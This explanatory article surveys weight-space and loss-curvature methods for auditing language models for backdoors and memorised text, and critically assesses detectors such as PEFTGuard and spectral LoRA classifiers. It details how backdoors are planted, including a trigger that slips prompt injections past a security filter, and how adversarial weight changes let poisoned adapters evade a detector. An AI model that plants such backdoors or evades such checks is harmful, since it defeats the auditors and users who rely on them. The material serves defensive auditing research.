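# Can the geometry of weights and loss reveal backdoors and memorised data in language models?

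## What are backdoors, memorised data and the geometry of a model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or a set phrase. Memorised text is training text that the model reproduces word for word, or nearly so, when given its beginning. Both come from training, which changes only the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. So a backdoor or a memorised passage must be in the weights. It is much less clear whether an auditor, meaning anyone judging a model that somebody else made, can find it without knowing the trigger or the training data.

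Some geometric methods compare the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model and study the size and direction of the difference. Others measure how sharply the loss, the number that training reduces, rises when the weights change slightly.

### Backdoors

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Developers usually train a large base model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, plants a backdoor while fine-tuning a model to name capital cities. Many of the questions include a guess. For example, a user asks for Peru's capital and adds that it is probably Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. But in one in eight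 training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Quito when the phrase comes before the question and Lima when it doesn't.

The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with a wrong answer is the payload. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its owner did not intend.

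Such an attack is judged by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measures it on 96 prompts, and a working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88 for these models with or without the backdoor. An owner who tests only ordinary questions would therefore not notice the backdoor. Khilar also trains on decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with honest answers, so that the model has to learn the specific trigger phrase rather than respond to any odd phrase at the start.

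A backdoor can be planted with far less than one poisoned example in eight. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the trigger would make the model write gibberish. A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them.

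### Memorised text

The usual test for memorised text splits a training passage into a prefix and a continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if $s$ directly follows some $k$-token prefix $p$ in the training data, and the model produces $s$ when given $p$ and made to choose the most likely token at every step. In the paper's example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. The paper's experiments required an exact match over 50 tokens, about 25 words.

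The test can miss memorised text. Carlini and colleagues tested a model of 6 billion weights on a sample weighted towards passages that recur in the training data. They extracted 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context, and 65% from the same model with 450 tokens. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a text was absent from training.

It can also overcount memorisation, because a capable model completes some passages that were not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model trained on other data, and it completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its definition, counting a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher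 probability than it gives to nearly all comparable passages from outside the training data. The comparison matters most for short texts. On Wikipedia entries, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of ten-token continuations from its training data and 1.84% of matching ones from outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to the text being predictable.

Backdoors and memorised passages are both narrow responses, tied to particular inputs, that a model can learn from few examples. The two can also overlap. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models frequently recited whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

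A memorised passage is one text, whereas a backdoor is a rule that also works on inputs that were not in the model's training data. Khilar tests on 24 capitals that the training examples leave out, and Souly and colleagues used different random gibberish in each document, so there was no single passage to memorise. Part of a trigger can also be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this way, one token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. A geometric sign of memorised text is therefore not necessarily a sign of a backdoor, and each needs its own evidence.

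### Weight matrices and their differences

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The weight difference is what fine-tuning did to such a matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

The reference model is a trusted model, usually the base model before fine-tuning. A 2-by-2 case shows how to read the difference:

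$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.3 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $\Delta W$ maps the input $(1, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.4)$, a vector of length 0.5, and maps $(0, 1)$ to the zero vector. So fine-tuning has changed the matrix's response to the first coordinate but not to the second.

Singular values measure this. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest length an output can have when the input has length 1. The next is the greatest length possible when the input must also be at right angles to the first, and so on. For the update above, they are 0.5 and 0. A different update, with 0.4 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has singular values 0.4 and 0.3. Both updates have an overall size of 0.5 by the common measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. But the first has all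 of its strength in one direction, while the second has 57% of its strength in its strongest direction (0.4 out of 0.7). Some detectors of poisoned models look for this concentration, on the hypothesis that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs few directions.

Many of the models that people share are LoRA adapters, small add-ons to a base model. In the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the original matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is the update:

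$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A constant factor also scales the product $BA$. The first update above has this form with $r = 1$, where $B$ is the column $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $A$ is the row $(1, 0)$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, a rank-1 update takes 24,576 numbers instead of about 151 million.

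At most $r$ singular values of $BA$ can be nonzero, whatever the adapter has learned. Low rank alone therefore doesn't indicate poisoning, and a detector has to use how strength is spread among the $r$ directions. An auditor can compute $\Delta W$ directly from an adapter file, which contains $B$ and $A$. If the publisher has merged the adapter into the base model or fine-tuned all the weights, the auditor needs the reference model to compute $\Delta W$ by subtraction.

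### The loss landscape and its curvature

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a given set of texts. Picture the loss as height and the setting of the weights as position on a map, and the result is the loss landscape, a surface with one horizontal dimension for every weight. With only two weights, $a$ and $b$, the arithmetic fits on a line. Suppose the loss is

$$L(a, b) = 50a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$$

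Its lowest point, or minimum, is at $a = b = 0$. The gradient lists the slope along each weight, here $(100a, b)$, and at the minimum it is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which give the rate at which those slopes change:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving $a$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. The same move in $b$ raises it by 0.005, a hundredth as much. The loss surface is therefore a narrow valley that runs along the $b$ direction, where it is nearly flat, and rises sharply in the $a$ direction.

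The numbers 100 and 1 are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the curvatures along its main directions. In this example each main direction is a single weight, but that is an accident of the example. Turn the valley by 45 degrees and the Hessian becomes

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, but the sharp direction is now the one in which both weights increase together. Curvature methods therefore identify directions in the space of all weights, and a single direction may involve many weights.

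Papers define "sharpness" differently. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the largest eigenvalue, which is 100 in the example. Others use the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), which is 101.

In practice researchers often move the weights by a small amount $\delta$ and record the change in loss. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives the standard approximation, in which $g$ is the gradient:

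$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

At a minimum the first term is zero, so the rise in loss depends only on curvature. Elsewhere the slope also contributes. If the example starts at $a = 0.1$, $b = 0$, where the slope along $a$ is 10, moving $a$ by another 0.1 raises the loss by $10 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 1.5$. Curvature accounts for only 0.5 of that. A model that is more sensitive to such nudges may therefore be further from a minimum rather than have higher curvature.

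The other practical difficulty is the size of the Hessian. Its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Finding even the largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation, and according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), most studies of it have been limited to models with around 10 million weights. Work on larger models relies on approximations such as K-FAC, which estimates the part of the Hessian for each weight matrix from two much smaller matrices.

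*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) explains the link between loss curvature and memorised text by brittleness. If a model gets a passage right only because it has stored that exact passage, a small disturbance of the weights involved makes the loss on the passage rise sharply, whereas the loss tends to rise more gently if the model relies on some general skill.

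That argument uses the loss on a single passage. Averaging the loss over many texts gives a different surface, where a direction that is very sharp for one passage may be almost flat. Similarly, an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot compute the loss on triggered inputs. The auditor has to work with the loss surface for clean text, to which the backdoor does not contribute directly.

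### Three questions for an audit

An auditor may want to know whether anyone planted something in the model, what they planted, and which weights encode it. Papers do not always distinguish these questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

Khilar's experiment bears on all three questions. The method scores every token in a vocabulary of 49,152 by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, and for the "Quartz ledger:" model the top candidate is "ledger". This only partly answers what someone planted, because it gives a piece of the trigger and nothing about the payload. If an auditor then tries likely phrases containing the word and the model misbehaves, that also confirms that someone planted something. The method does not establish which weights carry the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still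 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on the changes to those weights, even though they held a trace of the trigger.

For memorised text, an auditor may ask whether the model has memorised a particular passage, which passages it has memorised when there is no list of candidates, or which weights it uses to recite them. Auditors have a candidate to test far more often for memorised text than for backdoors, since a publisher can test its own books but nobody gives the auditor a list of possible triggers.

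A detector that only judges whether a model is poisoned usually gives each model a score, and its performance can be measured by the AUC and the false-positive rate. Suppose four clean models score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two poisoned ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned model scores above a random clean one. Seven of the eight possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.875; guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models flagged, which depends on the score the auditor chooses as a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 catches both poisoned models but also flags one of the four clean ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false positive but misses the poisoned model that scored 0.5.

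When poisoned models are rare, the false-positive rate matters more than the AUC. In a repository of 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, a detector that catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1% will also flag about 100 clean adapters. About ten in every eleven alarms will then be false. Small test sets cannot rule out such a rate, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean models could still have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

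### What the auditor holds

Every method needs the suspect model's weights or a way to query the model. Methods differ widely in the other resources they assume, and results obtained with more resources do not carry over to an auditor who has fewer.

An auditor needs a reference model to compute $\Delta W$. One is easy to get when the suspect is a fine-tune of a public model, but may not exist if the poison was present in the first training run. Clean fine-tunes of the same base model show what an ordinary $\Delta W$ looks like, which matters because ordinary updates resemble one another. Khilar found that the vocabulary token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Labelled poisoned models let the auditor train a classifier. The auditor also needs data to measure the loss or test whether the model has memorised a given passage.

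A weight-only detector judges a suspect model from its weights alone, without running it. One reason not to run the model is that it may do something harmful on an input nobody foresaw. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) adds two practical reasons: the compute needed to run an adapter grows with the number of test prompts, and those prompts have to come close to an unknown trigger.

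Four published set-ups make very different assumptions. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classify adapters without running them, but they first need hundreds of labelled examples. Khilar needs no poisoned examples and runs only the trusted base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues need no other model but run the suspect model many times. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) assumes the defender has a private set of clean test data but no trusted model for comparison.

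| Set-up | Reference model | Clean fine-tunes | Labelled poisoned models | Data | Runs the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Not needed: the adapter gives ΔW | 400 per base model | 100 per base model | None | No |
| Khilar | Yes | At least five | None | A few neutral sentence openings | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | None | None | Generic prompts | Yes |
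| *Unmasking Backdoors* | None | None | None | Clean test set | Yes |

Labelled poisoned models are the hardest requirement in the table to meet. An auditor can always make some by planting backdoors in copies of the base model, but these will contain only the triggers and payloads the auditor thought of, and a real attacker may have chosen others.

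## Can the spectrum of a weight update tell a poisoned adapter from a clean one?

The spectrum of a weight update is its list of singular values. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to concentrate an update's strength in one or a few directions because it is a simple rule, while ordinary fine-tuning should use more directions because it teaches many things at once.

Rough arithmetic shows how poisoned examples could dominate an update even when they make up 5% of the training data or less. Suppose that every example pushes the weights by one unit and that the update has 16 directions available. Five poisoned examples that push the same way add up to 5 units in one direction. Ninety-five clean examples that push in random directions mostly cancel out, leaving about 2.4 units in each direction (the square root of 95/16). The poisoned direction then stands out, though it would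 not with only one poisoned example in a hundred. But clean examples may not push in random directions. If they all teach the same answer format, their pushes add up too, and a clean adapter will also look concentrated.

Tran, Li and Madry applied a similar idea to training data in 2018 and found that poisoned examples form outliers in the statistics of a network's internal features. Their method needs the training data, which an auditor of a shared adapter rarely has.

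### From an adapter file to a score

The detector computes the singular values of $BA$, the product of the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, for each of the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in one layer of the model. These projections are the weight matrices that control what the model takes from earlier tokens.

It can do this without multiplying out the full matrix. A standard step, the QR factorisation, writes $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This gives

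$$BA = Q_B \,(R_B R_A^\top)\, Q_A^\top$$

The $Q$ matrices preserve lengths, so $BA$ has the same nonzero singular values as the small matrix in the middle. For a rank-16 adapter, that matrix is 16 by 16, while $BA$ can have millions of entries.

The detector then calculates five statistics. Two of them measure size: the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Two others measure how unevenly the singular values share out the total. Concentration is the largest value's share:

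$$C = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Entropy is high when the shares are nearly equal and low when one dominates:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few extreme values lie far from the rest.

If an update has singular values (9, 1, 1, 1), they sum to 12, so its concentration is 9/12 = 0.75. The shares are 0.75, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which give an entropy of 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84. An update with singular values (3, 3, 3, 3) has the same sum, but its concentration is 0.25 and its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible with four values.

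| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 9.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| (9, 9, 9, 9) | 9 | 18 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last row is the even update multiplied by three. Its concentration and entropy stay the same, but its largest singular value equals that of the concentrated update, and its Frobenius norm is about twice the concentrated update's. So anything that makes training change the weights more, such as a higher learning rate or more training steps, also affects the size statistics.

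Five statistics for each of four projections make 20 features. The detector standardises each feature, using its average and spread in a calibration set, and then combines them by logistic regression:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of standardised features, and the labelled calibration adapters determine the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Part of the calibration set is used to choose a threshold. If the clean and poisoned scores do not overlap, the paper's first version, from February 2026, sets the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. For example, if those scores were 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.5. If the scores do overlap, it uses the threshold that gives the largest difference between the share of poisoned adapters caught and the share of clean ones flagged.

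### The perfect score

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on three base models of 2 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on another 50 of each. The clean calibration adapters were trained on data from eight public datasets covering instructions, school mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension, general knowledge, code and text classification. The poisoned adapters were trained with a rare token or a contextual phrase as the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of their examples. Every adapter had rank 16 and targeted layer 21.

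The detector classified every test adapter correctly on all three base models. The February version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only the Llama model and summed the four projections' updates before computing the five statistics. It correctly classified 49 of the 50 clean adapters and 48 of the 50 poisoned ones. Summing the updates can hide a signal because a strong direction in one projection may cancel its opposite in another. The current version avoids this by treating the projections separately.

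Single features were less reliable than the combination. Some separated poisoned from clean adapters well on one base model, but the best feature differed between models. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that backdoors work mainly by concentrating an update, because concentration should then be among the best features on every model. In the February version, kurtosis and concentration together had about 80% of the weight in the score, while entropy had 4%.

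The choice of layer matters more than the rank. The team measured how well the groups separated by averaging four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the settings tested. At rank 16, this average was 0.27 for adapters at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. At layer 21, it was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. The February version had argued that a backdoor would blend into the noise at rank 32, but the average was only slightly lower there than at rank 16. The team chose the layer using adapters whose labels it knew. An auditor facing an unfamiliar attack cannot do that, and the attacker can choose which layers to change.

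The worked example in the February version is inconsistent. It lists a poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, which means the singular values must sum to about 9.2. But it also lists a Frobenius norm of 12.3, and a Frobenius norm can never exceed the sum of the singular values. The numbers may be only illustrative. If they came from the code, the code computes something other than the published formulas.

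### PEFTGuard

An earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), reached similar accuracy without assuming anything about singular values. It is a neural network trained to classify adapters from the entries of their weight updates. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. PEFTGuard stacks the full $\Delta W$ of every layer's query and value projections into one block. For Llama-2-7B, the block contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across each matrix, shrinks the block, and further layers use the result to classify the adapter as poisoned or clean.

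To train and test it, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The tasks include judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic, answering questions and following general instructions. Four of the attacks use very different triggers:

- RIPPLES inserts a rare string such as "cf" or "mn".
- InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, for instance "no cross, no crown".
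- Syntactic rewrites the input into a particular sentence structure.
- StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible.

The payload depends on the task. The backdoored news classifier outputs "World", the film-review classifier outputs "positive", and the instruction-following models produce toxic text. All the attacks poison 5% of the training examples.

On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of task and attack, with AUCs of at least 0.984. Separate classifiers for seven base models did equally well on one of the instruction-following tasks. The method also needed few labelled examples for its size, reaching 97% accuracy on that task with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

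These results are good evidence that the poisoned adapters in PADBench differ from the clean ones, but they do not show that the difference is concentration. PEFTGuard takes every entry of the updates as input, so it can also use the entries' positions. Its accuracy seems to depend on such detail. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages over regions of the matrices, accuracy on news adapters fell from 98% to 50%, which is chance level on a balanced test set. A layer that kept the maximum of each region instead gave 89%.

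### Differences other than the poison

A classifier uses whatever separates its two training groups, which might not be the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report their training settings, the ordinary datasets used for the poisoned adapters, or the attack success rates. If the poisoned adapters trained for more steps than the clean ones, their updates would probably be larger, and the two size statistics could separate the groups even if the poison left no trace. The same problem arises if the poisoned adapters came from a narrower set of tasks. Nothing in the paper indicates that either happened, but a perfect score does not rule it out.

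In some test sets, the size of the update alone can be enough to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also separated the two perfectly using simple statistics of the norm of $BA$, on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. This leaves open whether the result holds for larger models.

Without attack success rates, it is also unclear whether the detector found working backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 1%, some adapters may not have learned one. If the detector flagged those as well, it was responding to a trace of the poisoned data, which is still useful to an auditor but is different from detecting a working backdoor. PADBench also contains adapters with low attack success rates, but Sun and colleagues measured the rates and included these adapters deliberately, because a backdoor that works only some of the time can still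 do harm.

The clean test adapters came from only four of the eight calibration datasets, and none had been trained on code or classification. A classification adapter learns to answer with one of a few fixed labels, so its update could plausibly be concentrated even without a backdoor. The test therefore leaves out a group in which false alarms seem especially likely.

PADBench controls better for the task, since Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of the same task data for clean and backdoored adapters. But the clean subsets contain nothing like the trigger. An adapter poisoned by StyleBkd was trained on hundreds of biblical-sounding film reviews or news items, and a clean one on none. The classifier could be detecting the unusual text rather than the link between that text and a payload. A stricter test would train adapters in pairs, with the same data, settings and number of steps.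 Both adapters would be trained on text containing the trigger phrase, but only one would learn to respond to it with the payload. Khilar's decoy phrases serve a similar purpose.

### Attacks missing from the training set

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested poisoned adapters that used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set. Sun and colleagues tested how unfamiliar attacks affect PEFTGuard by training it on one attack against the news task and testing it on the other three. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUC.

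| Tested on | Trained on InsertSent | Trained on RIPPLES | Trained on Syntactic | Trained on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98% / 0.996 | 50% / 0.670 | 61% / 0.845 | 50% / 0.718 |
| RIPPLES | 54% / 0.851 | 100% / 1.000 | 57% / 0.828 | 50% / 0.795 |
| Syntactic | 54% / 0.892 | 50% / 0.722 | 99% / 0.998 | 50% / 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 64% / 0.965 | 50% / 0.662 | 95% / 0.986 | 100% / 1.000 |

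Accuracy on an unseen attack was 64% or lower in eleven of the twelve cases, although the AUCs were mostly much better than guessing. A classifier trained on InsertSent separated StyleBkd adapters from clean ones with an AUC of 0.965, but classified only 64% correctly. The ranking was almost perfect, but the threshold was wrong, and an auditor without examples of the new attack has no way to correct it. Training on three attacks helped considerably. Accuracy on the fourth rose to between 90% and 95% with a training method that pulls adapters of the same class together and with the weights of three classifiers averaged.

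The spectral detector did worse in its one independent test. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) ran the February version on the same four attacks from PADBench. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on another, its average AUC was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. When they trained it on three attacks and tested it on the fourth, the average was 0.468. On InsertSent the AUC was 0.366, so the detector tended to score poisoned adapters as less suspicious than clean ones.

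This test is not entirely fair to the current version of the detector. Pitzalis and colleagues used the old five features from one layer, and PADBench provides only the query and value updates, so the 20-feature version could not run on it in full. They were also comparing the method with their own detector. But the adapters in PADBench are closer to ordinary ones because they change many layers, and the result shows that a detector can be highly accurate on familiar attacks yet unable to recognise others.

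Their own detector suggests that some information in the spectrum does carry over. It uses logistic regression and computes similar statistics separately for every layer and for each attention head, a block within a projection that works in parallel with the others. Its average AUC on an unseen attack was 0.872 after training on one attack and 0.943 after training on three. So the February version may have failed because it used a single layer and merged everything in it. But the most important features changed with the attack (for RIPPLES, they were concentration and kurtosis), and Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that their detector combines several properties rather than finding one universal sign of a backdoor.

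An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test this, but Sun and colleagues did. Adding random noise to the weights never got a poisoned adapter past PEFTGuard. They then tested an attacker who trains a copy of the detector on the same data and uses it to find small weight changes that make an adapter look clean. With changes of medium strength, 65% of the altered adapters evaded PEFTGuard and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, but the average attack success rate fell from 0.999 to 0.79.

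At this strength, the damage from such changes seems to hinder the attacker less than Sun and colleagues believe. The success rates varied widely between adapters, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so many backdoors probably still worked almost every time. An attacker can alter many adapters, test each one and publish only the best.

### How many flagged adapters would be poisoned?

Even if the 50 clean test adapters are a fair sample of what people upload, the false-positive rate $f$ could be nearly 6%. When $f$ is 5.8%, the chance of no alarm on 50 clean adapters, $(1-f)^{50}$, is still about 5%.

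If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned (an assumed rate, not a measured one) and the detector catches them all, the share of flagged adapters that are really poisoned is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.058} \approx 0.017$$

In a repository of 10,000 adapters, that means about 590 are flagged, of which 10 are poisoned. This size is realistic, since Sun and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already had more than 10,000 adapters in January 2024.

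Together, the test sets for the three base models contain 150 clean adapters, none of which were flagged. This lowers the upper limit on the average false-positive rate to 2%. If the rate were that high, fewer than 5% of flagged adapters would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the rate would have to be 0.1%, and showing that a detector achieves this would take about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

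A detector with many false alarms could still be useful as a first filter. In the worst case above, it would cut the number of adapters that need slower tests from 10,000 to about 590. But that only helps if it seldom misses a poisoned adapter. A detector that caught 50 out of 50 could still miss up to 6% of attacks like those in the calibration set, and that result puts no limit on its miss rate for other kinds of attack.

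## Do weight-only detectors carry over to other models, sizes and training methods?

Public repositories hold adapters for many base models, trained in many ways. The detectors with perfect scores above, including the 20-feature detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, were calibrated and tested on the same base model. Two single-author preprints from 2026 tested whether detectors still work when the model or the training method changes.

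### A statistic that worked on one model

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle poisoned a security filter, an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B that labels prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. An injection is text that tries to make a model disobey its instructions. The clean training set has 546 examples. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injection examples, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) in front of each, and labelled the copies BENIGN. An attacker who knows the phrase can then get injections past the filter. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect, 15 gave an average attack success rate of 31%, and 25 gave 100%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

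The main test used 34 adapters, of which four were clean and 30 were trained on data that included 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three random seeds for each number. All 34 had rank 16, were trained for 200 steps and changed seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, for a total of 196 modules per adapter. Longer training or a different task therefore cannot explain a difference between the groups, but exposure to the trigger's unusual text still could, as in PADBench.

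Lelle's best statistic starts with the size of the update in each module:

$$n = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the matrix. Dividing by the square root of their product gives the typical size of one entry, so matrices of different sizes can be compared. The statistic is the standard deviation of $n$ across the 196 modules, so it measures how unevenly training changed them.

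Suppose four modules have sizes 1.6, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.4. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.4. If poisoning adds 0.1 to the two larger ones, the mean rises to 2.05 and the standard deviation to 0.45. If it adds 0.1 to all four, the mean rises to 2.1 but the standard deviation stays at 0.4.

On Qwen 1.5B, poisoning mostly enlarged the MLP modules, which were already large. The MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Its matrices grew by 1.9% to 2.9% on average, and the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, which gives an AUC of 1.000.

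Most measures of spectral concentration did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, which is further evidence against the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. But the average entropy of the MLP updates was lower in poisoned adapters, as the idea predicts, and had an AUC of 0.917, so Lelle goes too far in calling the idea "decisively rejected".

The margin was also small. In units of $10^{-5}$, the clean adapters scored from 10.24 to 10.52 and the poisoned ones from 10.62 to 11.19. Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the spread of the clean scores, but by these figures it is about a third of the range of the clean scores. The threshold is the highest of the four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above all four, so the expected false-positive rate on new clean adapters is 20%.

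Lelle also used activation patching to test which matrices the backdoor depends on. This involves running the poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of chosen modules with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's "down" matrices in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the "gate" matrices, which had grown the most, cut it to 10% at best. So the size of the change did not show which matrices mattered most, although this experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one.

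### The same statistic on other base models

Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model and a smaller Llama model, with the same task, trigger and training settings. The table gives AUCs for the standard deviation of the module sizes and for their mean.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
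| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the 7B model, although the backdoors were no weaker there. Fifteen poisoned examples gave a 96% attack success rate on the 7B model, compared with 31% on the smaller one, yet the 7B adapters trained with them had the same average score as the clean ones.

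The cause was the random seed. LoRA training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different updates. On the 7B model, all adapters trained with seed 1 scored from 5.73 to 6.00, and all those trained with seed 2 from 6.14 to 6.38. Every poisoned adapter from seed 1 therefore scored below the clean adapter from seed 2. Lelle attributes this to the random starting weights, but the seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

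The size of the problem depends on how far poisoning shifts the average score compared with the standard deviation of the clean scores. On the 1.5B model, the shift was 0.46 and the standard deviation 0.11, a ratio of about 4.2. On the 7B model they were 0.053 and 0.21, a ratio of about 0.25. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and $d$ is this ratio, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

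where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 4.2 gives an AUC of 0.998 and a ratio of 0.25 gives 0.57. The measured 0.645 may be flattering, because the four most heavily poisoned adapters all used seed 42, which tended to give high scores. Testing more clean adapters would pin down the clean average, but it would not reduce the variation between seeds.

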